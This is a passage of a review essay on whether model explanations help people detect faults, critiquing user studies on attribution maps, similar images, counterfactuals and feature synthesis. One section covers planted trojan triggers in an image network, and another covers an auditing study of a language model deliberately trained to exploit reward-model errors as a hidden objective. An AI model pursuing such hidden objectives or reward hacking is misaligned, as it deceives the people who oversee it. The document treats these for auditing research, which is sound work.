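A user who suspects nothing in particular has to trust that a highlighted tag matters to the model. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) give more reason to doubt this in *Feature salience*, published in February. They added a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs and trained convolutional networks under three conditions. In the first, the watermark was a shortcut because it appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each. In the third, the training photographs had no watermarks.

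The networks in the first condition learned the shortcut. Their area under the curve was 0.92 on test photographs with the same bias and fell to 0.79 when cats and dogs had watermarks equally often. Networks trained on photographs where watermarks were equally common for both animals scored 0.89 on both test sets.

Clark and colleagues then divided the average attribution inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. If attributions reflect what a network has learned, this ratio should be much higher for networks that use the watermark as a shortcut. With all five methods they tested, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP, the ratio was about 2 when the picture had a watermark and about 1 when it didn't, however the network had been trained. The presence of a watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the ratio, while whether the watermark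 had been a shortcut or equally common in both classes during training explained only 2 to 3 per cent. The ratio was highest for networks trained on pictures without watermarks.

The maps also looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all. The colour coding affected the maps too. When the researchers reversed it so that dark pixels had the high values, Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. The pictures still contained the same information, and the networks classified them about as well as before.

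An attribution method can be correct to highlight a watermark, because a good network may use the watermark to work out what the animal underneath looks like, much as a person would mentally subtract it. Clark and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor. The networks trained with equally common watermarks performed about as well on pictures without them, so a developer who tried to fix such a network because of the highlighting might only make it worse.

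These results are a strong warning, but they don't show that attributions contain no information about the model. The small difference between the shortcut networks and the others was consistent across methods. It might have been larger with a stronger shortcut, since the watermark was an imperfect clue and the networks still relied heavily on the animals. The researchers used one type of network and the methods' default settings. They also took absolute values, which removes the distinction between evidence for and against "dog". They tested no people, although anyone looking at these maps would probably notice the watermark.

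For a user, the trouble is that a highlighted tag may barely change the odds that the model is faulty. Suppose that one network in ten relies on a tag, and that maps highlight the tag for 90 per cent of those networks and 60 per cent of the others. These are invented figures, but they give

$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{highlighted}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.6} \approx 0.14$$

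The probability of a fault rises from 10 per cent to 14. That increase does not justify rejecting the model, but it is enough reason to paste the tag onto a few hundred other X-rays and count how many predictions change. The participants in the 2022 study had to give a rating based on what they saw in the maps, without first running a test like this.

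## How can an explanation make people worse at finding faults?

An explanation does harm when people do worse with it than they would have done without it, whereas one that teaches them nothing wastes only a little time. Im and colleagues, for example, found that accuracy fell when people were given SmoothGrad maps. Some of the best-known warnings about explanations come from studies with neither a placebo nor a group without explanations, so participants might have missed just as many faults anyway.

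### The apartment with three bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues found a harmful effect with a very simple model. They ran four experiments with 3,800 online workers in total, and registered their hypotheses before each. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear regression model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and the researchers either showed or hid its coefficients. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the model's price for an apartment was the same in every version. In the first two experiments, a further group had no model.

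Showing people the coefficients of a linear model serves much the same purpose as showing them a feature attribution. In this model, each bathroom added $350,000 to the predicted price and each square foot added $1,000. The model did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it overpriced apartments with too many bathrooms for their number of bedrooms.

After ten ordinary apartments, participants priced two odd ones. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Its bathrooms added $1.05 million to the model's price.

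The coefficients showed the cause of this mistake, but people who saw them corrected it less than people who saw only the model's price. Their estimates for the three-bathroom apartment stayed closer to the model's (p = 0.003). The apartment was invented, so it has no true price, but people without a model gave lower estimates than any group with one. Seeing the two-feature model's coefficients also made people the best at predicting its prices (forward simulation), yet this didn't help them notice that its price for this apartment was wrong.

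The result for the real apartment is harder to interpret. The paper reports that, in the first experiment, showing the coefficients made people's estimates much less accurate (F = 31.98), but the groups didn't differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's price (F = 1.03). The model's price was too high, so among estimates between the true price and the model's price, those closer to the model's are less accurate. The two tests should therefore have roughly agreed, unless many people guessed outside that range.

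The researchers suspected that the coefficients overloaded people, who then overlooked the odd layout. Another possible cause was that, in the first two experiments, participants guessed what price the model would predict before they gave their own, and that guess stayed on the screen. Those who saw the two-feature model's coefficients guessed its inflated price fairly accurately, which may have pulled their own estimates up. The later experiments changed this step. The table shows how much less people corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment when they saw the coefficients. The differences are in standard deviations, calculated from the reported test statistics.

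| Experiment | People with a model | What participants did first | Reduction in correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 998 | Guessed the model's price | 0.19 |
| 2 (prices a tenth as high) | 598 | Guessed the model's price | 0.34 |
| 3 | 802 | Priced all 12 apartments without the model | 0.01 |
| 4, no warning | 397 | Saw the model's price | 0.37 |
| 4, with warning | 403 | Saw the model's price and a warning | 0.00 |

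In the fourth experiment, participants didn't guess what price the model would predict, but the effect still appeared. Anchoring on that guess therefore can't fully explain the effect.

The researchers tried to remedy this with a warning in red that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked people to take it into account. The estimates of people who read it were about a third of a standard deviation further from the model's price. For the apartment in the table, the warning also removed the difference between people who saw the coefficients and people who didn't. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the difference fell from 0.35 to 0.17, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

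The researchers could write this message because they knew which apartments were odd. They suggest a second model could detect unusual cases automatically. That might work for an apartment unlike any in the training data, but it wouldn't help with a fault that affects ordinary inputs, such as the one in a wolf detector trained on snowy photographs.

Besides overload, another plausible cause is that the coefficients made the high price seem justified. Anyone who accepts $350,000 as the going rate for a bathroom has a reason to accept the total. Pricing the apartment beforehand, or reading a warning about its bathrooms, would counteract this as well as overload. If overload were the only cause, eight coefficients should have made people miss the mistake more often than two, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw no strong effect of the number of features on whether people caught it. They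 did find that people who saw all eight coefficients did worst on ordinary apartments, although they only looked for this pattern after seeing the data.

These experiments measured how accurately participants estimated individual prices. Nobody asked them whether the model had a systematic defect. The researchers, by contrast, read the coefficients to look for weaknesses, saw that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, and designed the odd apartments accordingly. They say this would have been harder with a black-box model. So the same display may distract someone using a model but help someone debugging it.

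### Data scientists and the spike at age 38

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave professionals a task much closer to debugging. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then planted such problems in US census data on income and watched 11 data scientists explore the data and a trained model. Finally, they surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience online.

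In the hands-on sessions, five people used SHAP to explain a model built from many decision trees. The other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which gives each feature $x_j$ its own function $f_j$ and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Each function depends on one feature, so people can plot it and see how much that feature contributes at any value. The researchers asked a question about each affected feature and counted a problem as noticed if the answer mentioned any confusion, suspicion or need for more testing.

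| Planted problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Set age to 38, the average, for 10% of people earning over $50,000 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, as two features | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Sorted weekly working hours into four broad bands | 3 of 11 |

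Participants noticed a planted problem 11 times out of a possible 44. The paper's average of 2.5 issues identified per participant is out of six, two of which were not planted. Ten people recognised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model.

The false ages made the model's predictions spike at 38. Some participants saw the spike but treated it as a fact about income rather than as a fault. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the ages, found that the result matched SHAP, and concluded that all was good. The two matched because the test and the model had both used the same corrupted column. On average, participants rated their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0 out of 7.

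Everyone in these sessions had a tool, so the results can't show that the tools made people worse at finding problems. A group with a plain chart of the number of people at each age would have been a useful comparison, because that chart would also have had a spike at 38.

The survey tested whether people's judgements depended on what the plots showed. Participants couldn't explore the data themselves. About half saw the correct SHAP or GAM plots. The others saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This is a tougher test than a placebo because the rearranged plots give people false information about the model.

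People who saw the rearranged plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had taken in some of what the plots showed. But they weren't significantly less willing to deploy the model or significantly more likely to voice a suspicion about the data, the model or the tool. Across the whole survey, about two thirds of participants rated the model as ready for deployment. With about 100 people in each group, the survey would often have missed a difference smaller than 0.4 standard deviations.

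Many participants couldn't have used the plots properly, because they didn't understand what the plots showed. One axis of each of the three types of plot showed a score, such as the SHAP value. At most 5.6 per cent of participants described that axis accurately, and about half misunderstood it, often mistaking the score for the model's prediction.

The researchers conclude that data scientists trust these tools too much. That fits how people talked about the plots, but most of those who gave high deployment ratings relied on intuition from earlier projects instead of studying the explanations. They might have approved the model without any plots. The survey also had no version with clean data, so we can't tell whether the people who rejected the model were better at spotting faults or just stricter. Its findings concern the decision to deploy, while the hands-on sessions come closer to measuring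 fault-finding.

### Worse than a placebo

Dinu and colleagues included the control that Kaur and colleagues lacked. They showed 796 online workers explanations of two models that predicted the nightly price of Airbnb listings, and asked which model would be more accurate on new listings. Each person made ten choices. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The new listings were from New York, so the New York model was the right choice, even though the Los Angeles model had scored better on validation data from its own city.

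For each choice, the screen showed both models' predictions and errors for one listing and a bar chart of the most important features. The bars came from SHAP, from the weights of a ridge or lasso regression (linear models that penalize large weights), or, for the placebo explanation, from random numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, with the difference in test accuracy between the two models in brackets.

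| Explanation | 19 features | 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% (0.008) | 46.7% (0.142) |
| Lasso | 54.1% (0.011) | 54.3% (0.148) |
| SHAP | 52.6% (0.197) | 69.5% (0.361) |

With 27 features, people who saw the real ridge weights did 13.5 points worse than a placebo group who saw random ones. The placebo group did surprisingly well, given that random weights contain no information about the models. Dinu and colleagues suggest that these people chose the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them, although the instructions warned that this wouldn't always work. That rule gives the right answer in six of the ten examples with 27 features and five of the ten with 19, which matches the placebo group's results almost exactly. If this is correct, the real weights may have done harm by distracting people from the errors, which were a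 more useful clue. The researchers call this explanation speculative and say it needs its own experiment.

The table is a poor guide to which method is best. SHAP had the highest score with 27 features, but its two models also differed the most in accuracy, so choosing between them may have been easier. With 19 features, the two ridge models were almost equally accurate, as were the two lasso models, so choosing the "wrong" one would hardly have mattered. The poor ridge result with 27 features is more convincing because the two lasso models differed in accuracy by about as much as the two ridge models, and people did better with lasso.

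Dinu and colleagues allowed for repeated answers with a statistical model in which each person has an ability $\alpha$ and each listing an easiness $\beta$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \text{logit}^{-1}\big(\alpha_{\text{person}} + \beta_{\text{listing}} + X\theta\big)$$

The last term includes the type of explanation, the number of features shown and the participants' backgrounds. Differences between listings mattered more than nearly every other factor, so ten different listings might have given a rather different result for ridge. The number of features shown ranged from 1 to 19 and had no detectable effect, which is some evidence against the idea that longer explanations generally overload people.

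Choosing between two models is closer to fault-finding than estimating a price is, because the Los Angeles model had a real defect for this purpose. But participants never had to say what was wrong with it, and they had to choose one of the two models, whereas a developer could reject both.

### Maps that favoured the biased model

*Do explanations expose bias?* (Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attribution maps could lead people to prefer a biased model. The study used convolutional face-recognition models trained on synthetic faces. The fair model's training set was balanced, while one biased model's set showed dark-skinned faces only from the front and another's showed light-skinned faces only from the front. Forty people compared LRP maps from the models in 32 trials each.

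People chose the fair model over the one with the dark-skinned pose bias 52.8 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing (p = 0.36). When the fair model was paired with the one with the light-skinned pose bias, they chose the biased model 58.1 per cent of the time (p = 0.005). Their confidence was not consistently related to which model was fair.

The p-value makes the second result look stronger than it is. Rodrigues and colleagues used a binomial test, which assumes every choice is independent. They appear to have pooled all the answers without allowing for who gave them, because their p-values are about what this test gives for 300 choices per pairing, or seven or eight from each person. If two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, 300 choices carry about as much information as 130 independent ones, and the p-value rises from 0.005 to about 0.06. The result would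 still be significant if the correlation were below about 0.16.

The experiment is still good evidence that the maps didn't reliably expose the bias, because even the better of the two results was only 52.8 per cent. That is understandable, because a model that has never seen a dark-skinned face in profile may have learned too little about some faces without learning to rely on any particular part of a face, and it isn't obvious how a heat map of one picture could show that. The preference for the biased model comes from comparing it with only one fair model, so it could reflect a quirk in how those two networks' maps looked. Participants were choosing between models, as in the Airbnb experiment, but the planted fault was one of fairness, so this experiment does measure a kind of fault-finding.

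### How the drawing can hide the bias

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025, IEEE VIS) tested whether the design of an explanation affects whether people notice a bias. In 11 surveys, 818 people, mostly not experts in machine learning, looked at a model's loan recommendations in seven cases. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex, and in a test it approved 24 per cent of men and 1.4 per cent of women. In one of the seven cases, a man and a woman who differed only in sex received different recommendations.

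Six of the surveys compared existing ways to display an explanation. Four of the displays show a score for each feature: two SHAP charts, a LIME chart and a table from the ELI5 software package. Ceteris-paribus profiles plot how the prediction would change if one feature changed, and Anchors gives an if-then rule that is enough to determine the prediction. The researchers scored how well people understood the model's output and each feature's influence, how biased they thought the model was, and how much they trusted it.

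| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall chart | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People understood the two displays without explicit feature scores much less well. With those displays, they also saw less bias and trusted the model more. The researchers gave all the displays the same contribution values and feature order, based on SHAP, so the displays differed mainly in how they were drawn. LIME's good score is therefore evidence about its bar charts and table, not about whether its attributions are more accurate than those of other methods.

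Three further experiments changed the display or the model. In one, people saw the same type of display for either the biased model or a fairer one. The researchers had trained the fairer model to approve men and women, and older and younger people, at similar rates. People who saw the fairer model gave lower bias scores, by 0.33 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the biased model would give the higher score about 59 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 50 per cent expected if people could not tell the models apart.

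In another experiment, everyone judged the biased model. One version of the display added ceteris-paribus profiles that appeared when people moved the mouse over a feature, and the other left out the axes to simplify the chart. People perceived the model as less biased with the first version, by 0.27 standard deviations, and trusted it more, although they understood both versions about equally well. This difference in perceived bias was almost as large as the one from making the model fairer. Because the versions differed in both the profiles and the axes, the experiment can't separate their effects.

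These results have a statistical problem similar to the one in the face-recognition study. In a third experiment, adding explicit values to the ceteris-paribus profiles raised perceived bias by 0.22 standard deviations, with a reported p < 0.001. With about 75 people in each group, a difference of that size would normally give p ≈ 0.18. But each person judged seven cases, which makes about 525 answers per group, and with that many the same difference would be significant at the reported level. The researchers therefore seem to have treated each answer as if it came from a different person. The true uncertainty is probably considerably larger than the p-values suggest, especially for the smaller effects.

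None of the surveys had a group without an explanation, so they can't show that any display was worse than none. They measured perceived bias, which is a reasonable proxy for noticing a fault when the model is biased, and trust, which is a worse proxy. Participants' trust was 1.26 standard deviations higher when they expected the model to give them a loan or agreed that it should refuse them one, a difference several times larger than the effect of either fairness or design.

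Some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory just because its inputs included sex and age. Their suspicion was reasonable, but they based it on the features' names rather than their scores. A developer could remove this warning sign by dropping sex from the inputs, but the model might still treat women differently based on their occupations and working hours.

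## Do other aids help people more than attributions do?

Developers can also study a model by looking at training images similar to a given image, altered copies of that image, or artificial images that lead to a particular prediction. A few experiments have tested these aids on people. Similar training images helped more than some attribution maps on one task, but a plain grid of examples did about as well as a far more elaborate explanation.

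### Similar images from the training data

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 online participants to accept or reject labels from the image network ResNet-34. About half judged photographs from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 varied categories, and the rest judged photographs from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. Everyone saw the photograph, the predicted label and the network's confidence in it. Each person also worked in one of five conditions:

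- No explanation.
- A Grad-CAM map.
- An Extremal Perturbation map, which marks the small set of pixels that gives the network the most confidence in its label.
- A map from a separate network that highlights the most prominent object in any photograph, which serves as a placebo.
- The three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph, judged by the classifier's activations in its last convolutional layer.

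Each participant judged 30 photographs. About a third had correct labels, and another third were ordinary photographs that the classifier got wrong. The rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the classifier fail. The table gives the average percentage of correct decisions.

| Explanation | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
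| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Placebo map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people shown similar images did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM or the placebo map (p < 0.035). The paper reports no significant advantage for similar images over no explanation, and neither attribution method significantly beat the placebo. In one example, the classifier had labelled a bee eater "lorikeet". The similar images showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that bee eaters lack, while the Grad-CAM map only highlighted the bird.

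Before each question, everyone, including the group without an explanation, read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three randomly chosen training images of it. The extra benefit of the similar images must therefore have come from how closely they resembled the photograph.

On Stanford Dogs, people did significantly worse with either Extremal Perturbation or similar images than with no explanation (p < 0.024), while Grad-CAM made no significant difference. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the Extremal Perturbation maps covered large parts of the dog without picking out the feature that distinguished its breed, and that the similar images often showed a breed almost identical to the true one. But the evidence of harm is fragile. The researchers used a rank test, while a t-test on their reported averages and standard deviations gives p ≈ 0.07 for Extremal Perturbation and p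 ≈ 0.10 for similar images. They also compared ten pairs of groups on each dataset, which makes a chance finding more likely.

### Why did people do worse on dogs?

Two thirds of the labels in this experiment were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67 per cent. All five groups did worse than that on dogs. Anything that makes people more willing to accept labels will lower their score in such a test, even if they are just as good at telling correct labels from wrong ones.

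This seems to be most of what happened. The next table covers only the unaltered dog photographs. The signal to detect is a wrong label, and d′ and c are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Explanation | Rejected wrong labels | Rejected correct labels | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 24.9% | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Grad-CAM | 39.5% | 22.2% | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 32.5% | 21.0% | 0.35 | 0.63 |
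| Placebo map | 46.2% | 28.8% | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Three similar images | 33.0% | 20.4% | 0.39 | 0.63 |

People shown similar images or Extremal Perturbation explanations rejected fewer labels, whether correct or wrong. Their criterion for rejecting a label rose by 0.19 with either aid, about 2.5 times the standard error of that change if every answer were independent. Sensitivity fell by at most 0.12, which chance could easily explain. On ImageNet, however, similar images helped people reject wrong labels (63.3 per cent, against 60.8 without an explanation) and accept correct ones (89.3 per cent, against 85.6).

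Accepting more labels helps when most of them are right. Nguyen and colleagues also reweighted the results for unaltered photographs to match how often each kind occurs in the full datasets. By this measure, people shown similar images did best on dogs, at 82.9 per cent, although they had done nearly the worst in the first table. A rule that accepted any label with a confidence of at least 0.5 scored 81.1 per cent, which was better than people did in the other four conditions.

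On ImageNet, the best such rule scored 80.8 per cent after reweighting. People scored 84.8 per cent without an explanation and roughly 87 to 89 per cent with any of the three kinds of map. One of the three was a placebo, so part of the gain did not come from information about the classifier.

For debugging, the most important mistakes are probably the ones a classifier makes confidently, because its confidence score gives no warning of them. When the classifier was wrong with a confidence of at least 0.8, people rejected its label less than half the time, with or without an aid. Without an explanation, they rejected it 43 per cent of the time on ImageNet and 26 per cent on images of dogs. The figures were 45 and 19 per cent with similar images, and 40 and 20 per cent with Grad-CAM.

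The researchers also repeated the ImageNet task with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who knew these techniques well. The six who used similar images were right 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with 68.0 per cent for the five who used Grad-CAM. The paper calls this difference significant, but with so few people, a t-test on the reported figures gives p ≈ 0.09.

*Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) also found that information about similar images helped people predict whether a classifier would label a picture correctly. There were signs that this information influenced how people themselves classified the picture. That is a risk for someone checking a model, who needs an independent opinion to notice that the model is wrong.

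A possible remedy is to show images from several likely classes, so that a beagle labelled "pug" appears next to beagles as well as pugs. *PCNN* (2023) reports that people were more accurate with this method than when they saw five images from the predicted class alone. The beagle images give people more direct evidence against the label than pug images can.

### Do maps with better scores help people more?

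Researchers often score attribution maps automatically by how well the maps mark the object named in the label. Nguyen and colleagues tested three such scores, each of which compares a map with a box that people had drawn around the object. The first is whether the map's highest-valued point falls inside the box. The second, intersection over union, is the area shared by the map and the box divided by the total area they cover. The third counts a map as correct if a box drawn around its highlighted region has an intersection over union above 0.5 with the human-drawn box.

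The correlations between these scores and people's accuracy were 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. They ranged from −0.12 to 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets. People often made the right decision even when the map missed the object.

These correlations would probably be low even if good maps helped. Only about two people judged each photograph with each kind of map, so the accuracy for a single photograph is very noisy. The analysis also covered only correctly labelled photographs, which people mostly accepted anyway, so it shows little about whether better maps help people catch mistakes.

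These scores are also doubtful for debugging for a more basic reason, because a map that accurately shows a wolf detector relying on snow would get a bad score for missing the wolf.

### Sorted examples and altered images

A person can correctly reject the label "lorikeet" without learning why the classifier went wrong. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked people to work out which features a model relied on, to test whether explanations help more than looking at inputs and outputs. They mention that Twitter users looked at the results of the site's image-cropping algorithm and discovered that it favoured white people over people of colour.

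The researchers generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. Peeky has one pair of legs pulled in towards the middle, while Stretchy's legs point outwards. The researchers planted two shortcuts. When the leg position was ambiguous, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue. When the position was clear, Peekies tended to have cubic blocks and Stretchies rounded ones. Background and posture were unrelated to the class.

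Because the animals are imaginary, no participant has relevant prior knowledge. The planted shortcuts are also less obvious than dogs pasted onto a bamboo forest. In an earlier pilot with 30 people, *Two4Two* (2021) found that only 43 per cent identified the colour shortcut from example images.

In the main experiment, 240 people with academic degrees completed the task, and the researchers analysed the answers of 192. Everyone watched tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests, and then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model. They used one of three displays:

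- A grid of 50 pictures in five columns, sorted from those the model was very certain were Peekies to those it was very certain were Stretchies. This was effectively a predictions-only control.
- Counterfactuals, which show how a picture would have to change for the model to give a different answer.
- Concepts, which the researchers extracted automatically from patterns in the model's internal activations. Each row showed five pictures with the matching regions highlighted.

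The model was an invertible network, meaning that it can turn its internal representation back into a picture. It maps a picture $x$ to features $\varphi(x)$ and computes a score $f(x) = w^\top \varphi(x) + b$. To create a counterfactual, the researchers moved the features along the weights $w$ and converted the result back into a picture:

$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x) + \alpha w\big), \qquad f(\tilde{x}) - f(x) = \alpha\, w^\top w$$

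The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. A row of counterfactuals might show the same animal with its legs gradually moving outwards as it turns from blue to red. The table gives the percentage of people who judged each attribute correctly.

| Attribute (correct answer) | Sorted examples | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
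| Shape (relevant) | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| Average | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than sorted examples (p = 0.44). They helped considerably with colour, the harder shortcut to find, but led more people to think that the background mattered. The counterfactuals changed the background slightly, and 12 people wrongly took this as evidence that the model used it. A developer who made the same mistake would waste time fixing something harmless.

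With the sorted examples, people had to infer the shortcut from a pattern with exceptions. Many participants, whichever display they used, expected a hypothesis to hold in every picture and dismissed colour because they saw some blue Stretchies. Those who thought in terms of probabilities did better. This suggests that a few minutes of training in how shortcuts work might help as much as a better display, but the experiment didn't test that.

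The concept results are strange because scores fell below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. Calling every attribute irrelevant would give 40. Participants' comments show confusion. Some expected the display to highlight just the legs if leg position mattered, but it highlighted the whole animal. Confusion alone should produce scores near 50 per cent, so something must have led people consistently to the wrong answers. One person noticed that some rows did not highlight the background, yet 81 per cent of the group called the background relevant. The result shows that this display failed badly, but it is a poor basis for estimating how harmful concept explanations are in general.

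The true answers are also less clear-cut than the scoring suggests. Changing the block shape alone reversed the model's prediction in 3.9 per cent of cases, and bending the animal reversed it in 3.6 per cent. Sixt and colleagues count shape as relevant because it shifted the model's score in a consistent direction and bending didn't, but a participant could reasonably have disagreed.

Sixt and colleagues designed the pictures to challenge attribution maps, which can't separate colour from shape when both occupy the same pixels. The failure of the concept display, which also highlighted regions, is consistent with this argument. But they didn't test attribution maps, so an experiment is still needed to show how people do with Grad-CAM on these pictures.

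In the researchers' pilot studies, people considered a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased, so in the main experiment the researchers asked about relevance instead. The scores from that experiment measure whether people identified what the model relied on, not whether they would have rejected it.

### Artificial images that reveal a trigger

Sorted examples and attribution maps can reveal a fault only if someone has a picture in which it appears. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) studied faults that test data would not usually reveal. They planted 12 trojans, which are faults that make a network give a particular wrong answer when the input contains a certain trigger, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

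The researchers used three types of trigger, with four of each. Patch triggers were small images pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley emoji that made the network classify the photograph as a bullfrog. Style triggers changed the look of the whole photograph, for instance by giving it the texture of elephant skin. Natural triggers were ordinary objects, such as a fork that made the network classify the photograph as a cicada. The researchers altered or relabelled about one training image in 3,000 for each patch or style trigger, and one in 1,500 for each natural trigger. Patch triggers worked at least 92 per cent of the time, style triggers at least 82 per cent, and natural triggers only 31 to 43 per cent.

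They first tested attribution methods on an easier task than a developer would face. They ran 16 methods on 100 photographs that already contained a patch, using the ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with the same patch trojans. They scored each method by the correlation between its maps and masks of the patches. Most methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers one area of the picture at a time and records how the output changes, beat it consistently. LIME, the plain gradient and three other methods were modestly better than the edge detector on average.

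A map with a low correlation could still be useful. If it highlighted only the emoji's mouth, it would match the full square mask poorly, but a person might still notice the emoji. Participants didn't see these maps, so the experiment can't show whether the maps would have helped them.

They did test another family of tools, feature synthesis methods, on people. These methods generate an image that makes the network more likely to output a chosen label. A simple version starts with a random patch, pastes it into many photographs, and repeatedly adjusts its pixels until the network labels them "cicada". The resulting patch may contain fork-like shapes. These patches often look like noise to people, so some methods adjust an image generator instead, which tends to produce more recognisable objects. Another method, SNAFUE, searches a collection of real images for ones that affect the network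 similarly to the artificial patches.

The researchers tested nine of these methods and a combination of all nine, surveying 100 people for each, or 1,000 in total. For each trojan, people saw ten images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. With the best single method, people chose correctly 49 per cent of the time on average, according to Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, a report on a follow-up contest. The combination did better, but the difference was not significant.

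Some of those correct answers must have been guesses. If a share $k$ of people recognised the trigger and the rest guessed evenly among eight options, then

$$0.49 = k + \frac{1-k}{8}, \qquad k \approx 0.42$$

Even this may be too high, because a meaningless pattern can by chance look more like the right option than like the others. Every method failed on style triggers.

The two parts of this experiment don't directly compare attributions with synthesis. One gave attribution maps a correlation score for finding a patch in a picture, while the other had people use synthesised images to identify triggers of all three types. Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis methods "do more with less", which is true in that they don't need a picture containing the trigger. But the experiment doesn't show that they would help people find more faults than attribution maps would, since someone with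 an attribution map could also have seen the emoji in the picture.

The human task was easier than a real search in some ways. The researchers already knew which class each trojan produced, so they could generate images for "cicada" and ignore the other 999 classes. Participants didn't have to decide whether the network had a fault, and the study included no fault-free network on which to measure false alarms. A synthesis method will produce an image for any class, so a developer would also have to judge whether a strange image indicated a fault.

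In the follow-up contest, one team used a modified image generator to beat the earlier record on the same 12 triggers. The contest also included four secret natural triggers, which entrants could find by any means. Two of the five entries identified all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One of them used TextCAVs, a method related to TCAV that needs only a concept's name, not example pictures. That entry listed concepts that affected the faulty network more than they affected an ordinary ImageNet network. A developer may not have a sound network to compare against. The entrants were also specialists who knew there were four faults and which classes they affected, so their success doesn't show how often a developer would find a fault they hadn't been told about.

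Some more recent work on synthesised explanations hasn't tested whether they help people find faults. In a study of *DEXTER* (2025), which generates images to explain a classifier, 100 online workers judged how well the images matched the regions the classifier had attended to.

### A team search for a hidden objective

Professional auditors would normally combine several tools. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested this with a language model they had trained to exploit errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Four teams searched the model for worrying behaviour without knowing what the researchers had trained it to do. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model inputs and read its outputs.

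The three teams with full access found the hidden objective, and the fourth did not. The successful teams' techniques included searching the training data, probing the model's behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret.

This comes closer to a real investigation than a multiple-choice survey does, because the teams had to form their own suspicions. But it can't isolate the effect of any one tool, because the three teams with full access received the weights and training data together and could combine techniques as they liked. No team had the same access with only the sparse autoencoders removed, for example. The teams also had different members, and all of them examined the same model. With only four teams, even the value of full access is uncertain. If access made no difference and one team was bound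 to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that the team with limited access was the one that failed.

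## How do the task, the budget and the participants change the result?

Most experiments compare people who have explanations with people who don't. Im and colleagues also varied when people could see the explanations. Some participants saw attribution maps only while learning how a model behaved, and others also saw them during the test. With SmoothGrad, the first group got 80.0 per cent of the questions right on one task, and the second group got 48.9 per cent.

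### Maps for learning and maps for the test

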